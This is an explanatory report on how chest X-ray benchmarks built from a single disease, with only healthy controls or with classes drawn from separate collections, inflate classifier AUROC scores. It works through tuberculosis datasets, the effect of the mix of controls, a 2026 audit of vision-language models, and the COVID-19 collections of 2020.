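# Single-Condition Chest X-Ray Datasets and Inflated Classifier Scores

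## What a chest X-ray benchmark measures, and how it can mislead

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, records how much of an X-ray beam passes through a patient's chest. Air-filled lungs let most of the beam through and look dark, while bone, the heart and fluid absorb more of it and look pale. Many diseases visibly change that pattern. Pneumonia and tuberculosis cause pale patches in the lungs. A pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, leaves a dark area with no lung markings. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the chest X-ray as the most common imaging examination in the world. Hospitals archive these images with radiologists' written reports, and researchers have released large numbers of the images, with patients' names removed, to train software that detects disease.

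The image also shows much that has little to do with which disease the patient has. For a standard frontal X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. When a patient cannot stand, staff bring a mobile machine to the bed and the beam enters through the front. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, point out that the heart looks larger in the front-to-back view, and that fluid around the lung, which forms a curved edge in a standing patient, spreads into a general haze in one who is lying down. Tubes, wires and pacemakers also show up, and Irvin and colleagues' software found support devices in 56% of their training studies. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, found that some of the images they checked from a Boston hospital had the patient's location,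 such as an intensive care unit, printed in the picture.

### Training, testing and the source of the labels

Researchers build a classifier by training a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable weights) on thousands of images, each labeled for the presence or absence of a disease. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished classifier gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each disease.

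Researchers then test the classifier on images kept out of training. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, shuffled 108,948 frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The images, labels, split and score together make up a benchmark, which lets other groups compare their classifiers on equal terms.

Some labels come from radiologists who look at the image. For *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) had three radiologists independently read each of 15,000 training images, and had two more senior ones settle disagreements on a further 3,000 test images. Other labels come from laboratory tests, as in TBX11K, a tuberculosis collection described in *Multimodal Learning with Privileged Report Supervision for Generalizable Tuberculosis Detection* (Rajaraman, Marini and colleagues, 2026). For collections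 of a hundred thousand images or more, though, software extracts most labels from radiologists' reports.

This software searches the report for disease names and then works out whether the radiologist affirmed, denied or doubted each one. It could mistake "cannot exclude pneumothorax" for a denial because the phrase contains "exclude", so Irvin and colleagues had to add a rule that checks for doubt first. In their training set, 4,576 studies have a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 have an uncertain one. Wang and colleagues checked their own software against reports that people had annotated by hand. About 90% of its pneumothorax labels were right, but only 66% of its pneumonia labels were. Bustos and colleagues doubt that software could match doctors on pneumonia from the image alone, since doctors also rely on symptoms, laboratory tests and a physical examination. In their own collection,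 physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a network trained on those labelled the rest.

### Working out a score by hand

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease ranks higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

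Take seven images, three from patients with tuberculosis and four controls, meaning images labelled as not having the disease. Suppose a classifier gives the tuberculosis images 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the controls 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three diseased images and four controls make twelve pairs. The image at 0.9 beats all four controls, while the images at 0.7 and 0.4 beat three each. That is 10 pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

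A clinic needs a decision threshold to act on the scores, and it calls any image scoring above that threshold positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the three diseased images, for a sensitivity of 67%, and correctly classifies three of the four controls as negative, for a specificity of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the one false alarm but cuts sensitivity to 33%. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it.

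Prevalence, the share of images or patients with the disease, is 43% in this example and often far lower in practice. Adding controls with the same distribution of scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If one patient in a hundred had tuberculosis, fewer than 3 in every 100 patients flagged at the 0.5 threshold would have it.

Suppose the control with a score of 0.8 has heart failure, with fluid in the lungs, and the other three are healthy. Without the heart failure patient, the classifier ranks all nine remaining pairs correctly, and its AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1 although the classifier has not changed. An AUROC therefore depends on the controls as well as the classifier, and a reader cannot interpret it without knowing who the controls were. Wang and colleagues' best network scored 0.81 for an enlarged heart, 0.79 for pneumothorax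 and 0.63 for pneumonia against controls, some of whom had other conditions and some of whom had none. If another classifier scored higher for pneumonia against only healthy controls, that would not show that it was better.

A classifier's score also depends on where the test images come from. An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training images, and an external test uses images from another source. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which the AUROC was 0.87 when the training and test images both came from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, and 0.74 when the test images came from the National Institutes of Health instead.

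### Large collections and single-condition collections

Five large public collections each cover many diseases. ChestX-ray14, the extended version of Wang and colleagues' set, has 112,120 images and CheXpert has 224,316, and both use 14 labels. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images, all from patients of one emergency department. PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, has more than 160,000, with labels for 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. VinDr-CXR is much smaller, at 18,000 images from two hospitals in Vietnam, but radiologists labelled every one.

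In these collections, the controls for any one disease include both people with some other disease (sick controls) and people whose chest X-ray is normal (healthy controls). The mix varies widely, with the label "No Finding" on 9% of the training studies in CheXpert, 33% in MIMIC-CXR and 71% in VinDr-CXR. A pneumothorax control is therefore usually ill with something else in CheXpert but usually healthy in VinDr-CXR.

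A single-condition collection contains abnormal cases of only one disease, with either healthy controls or no controls. The table lists the main ones. Most of the figures come from *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review by Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026). The TB Portals figures come from Rajaraman and colleagues, and the figures for the Korean set come from the survey *Computer-aided detection in chest radiography based on artificial intelligence*.

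| Collection | Disease | Size | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, US | Tuberculosis | 138 images (58 diseased, 80 controls) | Healthy, from the same screening programme |
| Shenzhen, China | Tuberculosis | 662 images (336 diseased, 326 controls) | Healthy, from the same hospital |
| Korean Institute of Tuberculosis | Tuberculosis | 10,848 images (3,828 diseased, 7,020 controls) | Healthy |
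| TB Portals, multinational | Tuberculosis | 5,038 patients, several images each | None |
| JSRT, Japan | Lung nodules | 247 images (154 diseased, 93 controls) | Healthy |
| Guangzhou, China | Pneumonia in children | 5,863 images | Healthy children |
| BIMCV-COVID+, Spain | COVID-19 | 2,265 images from 1,311 patients | None |
| RICORD, four international sites | COVID-19 | 998 images from 361 patients | None |

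Some datasets label only one disease but include patients with other conditions. TBX11K has 1,200 tuberculosis images, 5,000 images of healthy people, and 5,000 of people who are sick but don't have tuberculosis. The RSNA pneumonia set (26,684 images) and the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax set (12,047 images) both come from ChestX-ray14, whose patients have many different conditions, so the controls in both sets may have other diseases.

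The sets in the table are appealing partly because they are small enough for a student to download one and train a classifier on it in an afternoon. The collections with no controls are harder to use because a researcher has to find controls elsewhere to train a classifier.

### Three routes to an inflated score

A classifier may score very high on a single-condition collection because it recognises the disease, but there are three other possible causes.

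If every control is healthy, the classifier only has to separate abnormal lungs from normal ones. It can label any X-ray with a pale patch as positive and be correct, because no control has one. In a clinic, a patient with a cough may have pneumonia, cancer or an old scar, and the same rule flags all three.

If the diseased images come from one hospital or collection and the controls from another, each image's source matches its label. This is called source confounding. Any feature that identifies the source, such as the make of the machine, the image contrast or the lettering in a corner, then predicts the disease label.

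Finally, the diseased patients may already have been severely ill or under treatment when they had the X-ray. Treatment can leave tubes and drains visible on the X-ray, and advanced disease is easier to see than early disease. A classifier can do well on these patients but miss the mild, untreated cases that doctors most need help finding.

### Shortcut learning and spectrum bias

Machine-learning researchers mostly call these problems shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new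 images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, because it had used position and ignored shape.

At least three rules solve the original task. A model can classify the images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on images of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data indicates that the researchers wanted the model to use shape. This is why an internal test, however large, can miss a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcuts if the collection bias stays the same.

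In medicine the worry is much older. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. One of the two main faults they found was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some cancers release. A 2026 meta-analysis of the same antigen, *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, still lists among its limitations that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease.

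This fault is called spectrum bias, though Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really does vary between patient groups. The radiology review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* similarly explains that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group, and that the mistake is applying it to another.

Studies that recruit sick and well people separately are especially likely to overstate a test's accuracy. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns that they tend to include people whose status is more clear-cut than it would be in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In a practice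 where 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, a doctor who relies on those figures will think a positive result is right 78% of the time. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, and a positive result is right only half the time.

The two ideas overlap, but they are not the same. A shortcut, in the sense that matters for X-rays, is an image feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not a sign of the disease, such as a hospital's lettering or a drain. A spectrum effect needs no such artefact. A pale patch in the upper lung is a real sign of tuberculosis, and a classifier that responds to it is looking at the right part of the image. Its score is still too high if no control had a pale patch from another cause. (On Geirhos and colleagues' broader definition, "any patch means tuberculosis" would count as a shortcut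 too, since the rule fails on new kinds of patient.)

Shortcuts and spectrum effects need different remedies. Cropping out the lettering, or taking all the images from one hospital, can remove a shortcut but leave a spectrum effect untouched. An external test may not expose a spectrum effect either, because the score can stay high if the second hospital also supplies only healthy controls. Exposing it requires controls with other illnesses. Images of severely ill patients can have both problems at once, since the breathing tube is an artefact of treatment while the extensive shadowing in the lungs is a genuine but unusually obvious sign of disease.

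## Tuberculosis sets in which every control is healthy

Montgomery and Shenzhen, two of the single-condition collections listed above, have been the usual test sets for tuberculosis classifiers since the US National Library of Medicine released them in 2014. Every control in both is healthy, so they are useful for examining how much using only healthy controls can raise a classifier's score.

*Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* describes the Montgomery set as a sample of the images taken over many years by the tuberculosis control programme of Montgomery County, Maryland. The Shenzhen set is larger and comes entirely from Shenzhen No. 3 People's Hospital in southern China. The review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays* dates the set's collection to September 2012. According to a 2026 review, *Respiratory Disease Detection*, the hospital's outpatient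 clinics took the images as part of routine care, and some of the patients were children.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Annotations of Lung Abnormalities in Shenzhen Chest X-ray Dataset* that laboratory tests confirmed the tuberculosis where possible. Otherwise, doctors relied on symptoms, an X-ray that looked like tuberculosis, a good response to tuberculosis drugs, and the exclusion of other causes. Some images were therefore labelled tuberculosis partly because they looked like it, which tilts the sets towards cases that show up well on an X-ray. Two radiologists marked every abnormality in the 336 Shenzhen tuberculosis images and found signs of the disease in all but six. Their most frequent marks were small infiltrates (hazy pale patches, 163 marks), moderate infiltrates (147) and clusters of nodules (146). They marked only 45 cavities, the hollow spaces that are more characteristic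 of tuberculosis. Most of the abnormalities a classifier can find in these images are therefore the kind of patch that other lung diseases also produce.

Hansun, Argha and colleagues (2023), in *Machine and Deep Learning for Tuberculosis Detection on Chest X-Rays*, reviewed 47 studies found in a May 2021 database search. Shenzhen appeared in 36 and Montgomery in 29, while the next most common source, ChestX-ray14, appeared in four. From the ten studies that published enough detail, they estimated a pooled sensitivity and specificity of about 98% each. They asked future researchers to take more care in confirming the disease and timing the tests, but did not ask for the same care in choosing controls.

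There had already been a warning. For *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray* (2018), researchers trained a network on Shenzhen and then tried it on ChestX-ray14, where nearly half of the images are abnormal. Hansun and colleagues give the two AUROCs as 0.85 and 0.71. (The second number is hard to interpret, because tuberculosis is not among that collection's labels.)

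Researchers still use sets with only healthy controls despite the warning. In August 2026, *Few-Shot Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Tuberculosis Detection Using DenseNet* (2026) described a classifier trained on data that included sick controls but tested on a Pakistani collection of 2,494 tuberculosis images and 514 normal ones.

### TBX11K and its sick controls

*Rethinking Computer-aided Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TBX11K, a dataset with a class that the older ones lacked, "sick but non-TB". The extended version, *Revisiting Computer-Aided Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), explains why the class is needed. Collapsed lung tissue, fluid, masses and nodules can look much like tuberculosis, so a model trained with only healthy controls will raise many false alarms in a clinic.

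The images, one per person, come from several large hospitals in China. Of the 1,200 tuberculosis images, 924 show active disease, 212 latent disease and 54 both, and 10 are uncertain. The labels are public for a training set of 6,600 images and a validation set of 1,800, but the test labels are kept private for an online competition. The validation set has 200 tuberculosis images, 800 healthy controls and 800 sick ones. A researcher can therefore test a classifier on the same tuberculosis images against the healthy controls and then against the sick ones, changing only the controls.

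### The 2026 audit

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) ran that experiment in September 2026 as part of a larger audit, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. They tested four vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text. OpenCLIP was trained on general web images, BioMedCLIP on figures and captions from biomedical papers, MedSigLIP on medical images and text from several specialties, and CheXficient on chest X-rays. They ran each model on 12,200 images from Montgomery, Shenzhen, TBX11K and VinDr-CXR with five sets of wording, for a total of 244,000 scores.

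A vision-language model can classify an image without any further training. It converts the image into a long list of numbers and does the same with a sentence, and its training has made the two lists similar when the image and the sentence belong together. Akhtar and colleagues wrote four descriptions of tuberculosis, such as "a chest radiograph with tuberculosis", and four of its absence, such as "a chest radiograph with no evidence of tuberculosis". They averaged the lists for each set of four. If *a* is the image's similarity to the tuberculosis text, *b* its similarity to the other text, and *k* a scaling number that the model learned in training, the score is

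e^(*ka*) / (e^(*ka*) + e^(*kb*)).

The score lies between 0 and 1, and it passes 0.5 when the image is closer to the tuberculosis text. It only indicates which of two descriptions fits the image better, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that it is not a probability of disease. The wording of the descriptions is therefore part of the classifier, and changing it moved the AUROC by a statistically significant amount in 21 of 48 comparisons. The results below all use Akhtar and colleagues' main set of eight descriptions, which they call the clinical wording.

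| Model | Montgomery | Shenzhen | TBX11K, 800 healthy controls | TBX11K, 800 sick controls | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.306 |
| CheXficient | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.140 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.261 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.610 | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.075 |

The two TBX11K columns use the same 200 tuberculosis images and the same number of controls, so differences in the tuberculosis patients or in prevalence cannot explain the drop in scores. All four drops are far larger than chance would produce. OpenCLIP's score dropped least, but it was already low.

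The ranking of the models also changes. Against healthy controls, MedSigLIP scores well above CheXficient, and BioMedCLIP scores slightly above it. CheXficient scores above both when the controls are sick. A hospital choosing a model from the first comparison would pick the wrong one for a ward of patients with other lung diseases.

Models still make more errors with sick controls than with healthy ones when only their confident predictions are used. Akhtar and colleagues ranked the images by each model's confidence and averaged its error rate over every possible cut-off. For MedSigLIP, the average was 1.7% with healthy controls and 44.7% with sick ones. For CheXficient, it rose from 7.1% to 15.4%.

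TBX11K labels its sick controls only as "sick", without a diagnosis. Akhtar and colleagues could specify which disease they were comparing with tuberculosis because they used VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection labeled by radiologists. They scored its 164 tuberculosis test images against three groups of controls, and separately against everyone without tuberculosis.

| Model | No finding (2,051) | Pneumonia (210) | Lung tumour (73) | All controls (2,836) |
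|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 | 0.878 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 | 0.829 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 | 0.713 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.550 | 0.528 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round. With an AUROC of 0.331, MedSigLIP gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher tuberculosis score than a randomly chosen tuberculosis image about two times in three. The medical models' six AUROCs against the two named diseases are all below 0.5, although the uncertainty range for CheXficient on pneumonia (0.40 to 0.52) includes 0.5.

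CheXficient's developers used VinDr-CXR as one of their training sources. Akhtar and colleagues do not know whether the training data included the test images, and they treat the model's 0.878 as a within-dataset result, not an external test. Prior exposure would normally help a model, but CheXficient still ranked pneumonia and tumours above tuberculosis more than half the time.

The last column shows how easily a mixed test set can hide this. Because 72% of the people without tuberculosis had nothing wrong on their X-ray, the AUROCs against that whole group look respectable, at 0.88 and 0.83.

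### Why the mix of controls sets the score

The AUROC is the share of pairs, one diseased image and one control, in which the diseased image ranks higher. Suppose there are *P* diseased images, *H* healthy controls and *S* sick controls. The diseased images win *P* × *H* × AUROC(healthy) of the pairs against healthy controls and *P* × *S* × AUROC(sick) of the pairs against sick ones. Adding the two and dividing by the total number of pairs, *P* × (*H* + *S*), makes *P* cancel:

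AUROC(mixed) = [*H* × AUROC(healthy) + *S* × AUROC(sick)] / (*H* + *S*)

The AUROC against a mixed group of controls is therefore exactly the average of the AUROCs against each subgroup, weighted by subgroup size. This holds for any classifier and any way of dividing up the controls. In the seven-image example earlier in this report, all three diseased images scored higher than every healthy control, but only one scored higher than the patient with heart failure. The AUROCs against the two subgroups are 1 and 0.33, and their weighted average, (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.33) / 4, is the 0.83 found there.

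The TBX11K validation set has equal numbers of healthy and sick controls, so a model's score on the whole set should be the average of its scores against each group. For MedSigLIP, the average of 0.953 and 0.647 is 0.800, as Akhtar and colleagues report. The other three models' reported scores (0.795, 0.742 and 0.564) also match their averages to within rounding.

The half-and-half mix of controls is arbitrary, though. If 90% of the controls had been healthy, MedSigLIP would have scored 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.647, or about 0.92. With 10% healthy, it would have scored 0.68. Moving a tenth of the controls from one group to the other changes its AUROC by 0.03, and researchers could easily take a difference of that size between two models for an advance. A single-condition collection has only healthy controls, so it gives the highest score that any mix of the two groups could give.

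The share of healthy controls also affects which model scores higher. MedSigLIP beats CheXficient when more than 47% of the controls are healthy, and trails it when fewer are. The two nearly tie on the full TBX11K validation set, at 0.800 and 0.795, only because Liu and colleagues collected equal numbers of healthy and sick controls.

The formula can also give a model's score against sick controls from its scores against all controls and healthy ones. On VinDr-CXR, MedSigLIP scored 0.829 against all controls and 0.918 against the 2,051 with no finding, so it must have scored about 0.60 against the remaining 785, who had some finding other than tuberculosis. The same calculation gives 0.70 for CheXficient and 0.54 for BioMedCLIP. These are a little below the models' scores against TBX11K's sick controls (0.65 for MedSigLIP, 0.73 for CheXficient and 0.61 for BioMedCLIP), and the models rank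 in the same order. The two collections come from different countries and were labelled by different methods, but the results are similar once the healthy controls are excluded.

This arithmetic assumes that the score against each group stays the same. Sick patients at another hospital could be easier or harder to tell from tuberculosis patients than those in TBX11K, as the pneumonia and tumour columns show, so the 0.92 applies only to more people of the same kinds.

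### A detector that had not learned tuberculosis

If healthy controls reduce the task to telling abnormal lungs from normal ones, a system built only for that task should do well on Montgomery and Shenzhen. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren et al., 2021) had tested this some years earlier for a different purpose, to learn whether a general detector would flag diseases absent from its training data. The Google Health team trained a network on 250,066 X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities, each labelled only normal or abnormal, after removing every known case of tuberculosis. Some undiagnosed cases may have remained, which is hard to avoid in India.

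The general detector scored an AUROC of 0.95 on Shenzhen and 0.97 on Montgomery. These scores are in the same range as those of classifiers trained specifically on tuberculosis. Hansun and colleagues list one such network that reached 0.967 on Shenzhen, and a combination of networks that reached 0.991 on Shenzhen and 0.962 on Montgomery. The studies did not use exactly the same test images, so small differences mean little, but the general detector is plainly not at a disadvantage.

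A classifier can therefore score 0.95 on these sets without having learned what distinguishes tuberculosis from any other disease. One that had learned this would also score high, so a high score is evidence only that a classifier can recognise abnormal lungs.

Nabulsi and colleagues caution that a control labelled negative for tuberculosis could have some other abnormality, and they had no count of such cases. There can't have been many, because the radiologist they had read each image as normal or abnormal judged 95% of the Shenzhen controls and 96% of the Montgomery controls to be normal.

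The same detector scored much lower when the controls were patients whom doctors had suspected of having the disease. Nabulsi and colleagues tested it on X-rays from two Chicago hospitals, where patients had been tested for COVID-19 in March 2020, and it scored 0.68 and 0.65. In their 2020 preprint they explain that 25% of the COVID-negative images at one hospital and 32% at the other showed some other abnormality, which the detector flagged. Many patients with COVID-19 also have a normal X-ray. When the task was only to decide whether the image was abnormal, the detector scored 0.86 at both hospitals. The detector was as capable as before, but its scores for COVID-19 were low because "abnormal" and "has the disease" were no longer almost the same label, as they had been on Montgomery and Shenzhen.

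Nabulsi and colleagues presented their system as an abnormality detector, meant to move urgent X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue, and noted that the two tuberculosis sets do not represent a general screening population. The same kind of score is misleading when reported for a system advertised as a tuberculosis detector.

### Training with sick controls does not guarantee transfer

Akhtar and colleagues also trained a classifier on TBX11K, whose 3,000 sick controls might teach it to tell tuberculosis from other diseases. They started with ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it on 5,280 of the labelled TBX11K training images, using the other 1,320 to choose the best version. They did this five times with different random starting points and averaged the scores.

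The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the TBX11K validation set, with sick controls included. Healthy and sick controls have equal weight in that average, so by the formula above the AUROC was at least 0.998 against each group. The same classifier scored 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery.

Healthy controls cannot explain this drop. They are easier to tell apart from tuberculosis than sick controls are, and every control in the two external sets is healthy. A network that could tell tuberculosis from pneumonia should therefore have scored higher on those sets than on TBX11K. The images are not unusually hard either, since CheXficient scored 0.950 and 0.969 on them without the audit team training it on tuberculosis. The network most likely learned a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes within TBX11K but has little to do with the disease, so the drop is probably not a spectrum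 effect.

The five training runs had almost identical scores on TBX11K, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.075 on Shenzhen. Several different rules evidently solve the TBX11K task equally well, as in Geirhos and colleagues' example of the stars and moons.

Shawkat, Hasan and Hasan (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Tuberculosis Localization in Chest X-rays through Knowledge Distillation*, give some indication of what such a network might be using. They trained a ResNet-50 on the same images and made heat maps of the areas that most influenced its output. Many of these areas were irrelevant parts of the chest, away from the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the tuberculosis. The heat maps of a second network, trained to reproduce both the labels and the first network's scores, matched the boxes better. This evidence is only suggestive, because heat maps are imprecise and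 Shawkat and colleagues did not test either network on another hospital's images.

Akhtar and colleagues also checked whether any images appeared in more than one collection. Overlap was plausible because the TBX11K download includes copies of Montgomery and Shenzhen, which they left out. Training on the whole download merges collections and introduces the source confounding covered in the next section. They found no identical files across collections. They then reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its broad pattern of light and dark, and flagged any two images from different collections whose fingerprints differed by four bits or fewer. This produced 249 possible duplicate pairs involving 313 images, 109 of them from Shenzhen.

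Nobody checked whether the pairs were real duplicates, and different chest X-rays can look very similar at that level of detail. Akhtar and colleagues removed all 313 images to be safe and trained a new classifier. It scored 0.999 on the remaining TBX11K validation images, 0.733 on the reduced Shenzhen set and 0.678 on the reduced Montgomery set. The original classifier scored 0.633 and 0.627 on the same two reduced sets, so retraining raised the scores by about 0.10 and 0.05.

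The gain is odd because removing duplicates should have lowered the external scores if they had been leaking answers from the training set into the test. It was also unreliable, since two of the five runs got worse on Shenzhen and two got worse on Montgomery. I would not read much into it, except that a large gap remains, at 0.27 for Shenzhen and 0.32 for Montgomery.

This is one network with one training recipe, and other recipes generalize better. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning–based Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis on Chest X-ray*, built a classifier for an emergency department in Taipei. Their controls were a random sample of the department's other patients rather than healthy volunteers. The classifier scored 0.878 on the hospital's own images from a later year, 0.838 on Montgomery and 0.806 on Shenzhen. Its score dropped much less than ResNet-50's, but it still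 dropped even though the external sets have easier controls. Moving to a new source can thus lower a classifier's score by more than healthy controls raise it, so a modest external score on Shenzhen does not mean that its controls were hard.

### Mass screening

Healthy-control sets arguably suit tuberculosis screening. Screening programmes X-ray large numbers of people, most of them healthy, and the Montgomery set came from one such programme. If 95% of the people without tuberculosis are healthy, the formula gives MedSigLIP an AUROC of 0.94, which is the correct figure for that population.

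I think this is right up to a point, and more so if the programme sends everybody with an abnormal X-ray for a sputum test. A general abnormality detector will then do, because the X-ray only has to find people who need a closer look. But even when 90% of the controls are healthy, the sick 10% account for about 45% of the pairs that MedSigLIP ranks wrongly. False alarms also add to the burden of testing. Liu and colleagues point out that confirming tuberculosis by culture can take months and needs a high-security laboratory, which many hospitals in poorer countries lack.

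Not every screened population is mostly healthy. In a comment on the TBX11K web page, a researcher at Rutgers University's Global TB Institute says they are looking for a model to use on a screening group from South Africa and Uganda, whose negatives include people who have symptoms but not tuberculosis. The programme that screens immigrants and refugees bound for the United States separates the question of whether an X-ray is abnormal from whether it suggests tuberculosis. Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, trained models for the programme with a separate task for each question. A dataset with only healthy controls can measure performance only on the first task, detecting abnormal X-rays.

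### Diseases that look alike

Another reply is that people cannot do this task either, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Liu and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than ten years' experience to sort 400 TBX11K images into healthy, sick without tuberculosis, active tuberculosis and latent tuberculosis. The radiologist was right 68.7% of the time, or 84.8% if confusing active and latent disease did not count as an error. Shawkat and colleagues cite a harder test, with tuberculosis, a related lung infection and other diseases that imitate it. Senior lung specialists got 50.8% right and junior ones 47.5%, while a neural network got 66.5%.

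Classifiers show the same pattern. *Deep Learning-Based Decision-Tree Classifier for COVID-19 Diagnosis From Chest X-ray Imaging* (2020) reports 98% accuracy in separating normal from abnormal images but 80% in separating tuberculosis from other lung disease.

VinDr-CXR's labels show the overlap too. Of its 246 test images labelled as pneumonia, 36 are also labelled as tuberculosis. These make up more than a fifth of the 164 tuberculosis images. The radiologists either saw both diseases in them or could not choose between the two.

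Some of the fall from healthy to sick controls is therefore probably a limit of the X-ray itself, which more training cannot overcome. That limit does not make the healthy-control score a better guide to performance against sick controls, and it cannot explain the worst VinDr-CXR results. A model that could not tell tuberculosis from pneumonia would have an AUROC close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.33 means that the model detects a difference but usually gives the pneumonia image the higher tuberculosis score.

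A plausible explanation is that these models respond largely to how abnormal a chest looks, and that a lobe full of pneumonia or a large tumour looks more abnormal than a small patch of tuberculosis. Akhtar and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but do not establish it. They did not examine which parts of the images the models relied on, and VinDr-CXR's tuberculosis labels are radiologists' impressions without laboratory confirmation. TBX11K's sick and healthy groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as age or the X-ray machine used.

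The wording of the descriptions may also be a cause. One of the four "no tuberculosis" descriptions mentions a normal chest X-ray, and an image of pneumonia fits neither that nor a description of tuberculosis. But when Akhtar and colleagues used a pair of sentences that never mentions normality, MedSigLIP's score on the whole TBX11K validation set stayed at 0.800, and CheXficient's rose only from 0.795 to 0.800. They broke the TBX11K scores down by control group only for the clinical wording, so a gain against sick controls could have been offset by a loss against healthy ones.

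To decide between these explanations, researchers would need patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and sick controls with known diagnoses, all from the same hospitals. The top next step listed by Akhtar and colleagues is an independent clinical cohort with one standard for confirming tuberculosis and controls chosen in advance.

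## COVID-19 benchmarks that took each class from a different collection

The network that Akhtar and colleagues trained on TBX11K probably learned a shortcut, but they did not establish which one. The source of the shortcuts is easier to find for the COVID-19 classifiers of 2020, because researchers built the benchmarks by taking diseased images from one collection and controls from another.

### A collection made from published figures

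In the first months of the pandemic, hospitals were short of laboratory tests, and some results took days. Chest X-rays are quick and cheap, so researchers hoped that a classifier could find COVID-19 on them, but they had almost no images to train it on. In March, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) wrote in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* that no collection of COVID-19 chest images designed for computer analysis existed. They started one on GitHub with 123 frontal X-rays. To protect patients' confidentiality, they used only images that were already public, on websites and in medical papers. By June the collection had hundreds of frontal X-rays, and Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) described it in a second paper with the same title as the largest public resource of its kind.

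Images copied from journals differ from those exported from hospital archives. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, found arrows, numbers and letters on some of the GitHub images, and a blue or yellow tint on others. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, write that journals are likely to print severe or unusual cases. They also warn that many public collections accepted images from anyone, without assurance that the patient had COVID-19.

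The GitHub collection is nearly single-condition, but it includes a few patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Badola, Ambekar and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Augmented Architectures for Robust Classification of COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Images*, counted 41 such images. That is too few to train on, so researchers took most of their controls from older and larger collections. *Early Screening of SARS-CoV-2 by Intelligent Analysis of X-Ray Images* (2020) combined the GitHub images with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health to make four classes of 288 images each. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) also took positives from other sources, using 134 COVID-19 images from GitHub, 60 from 43 journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

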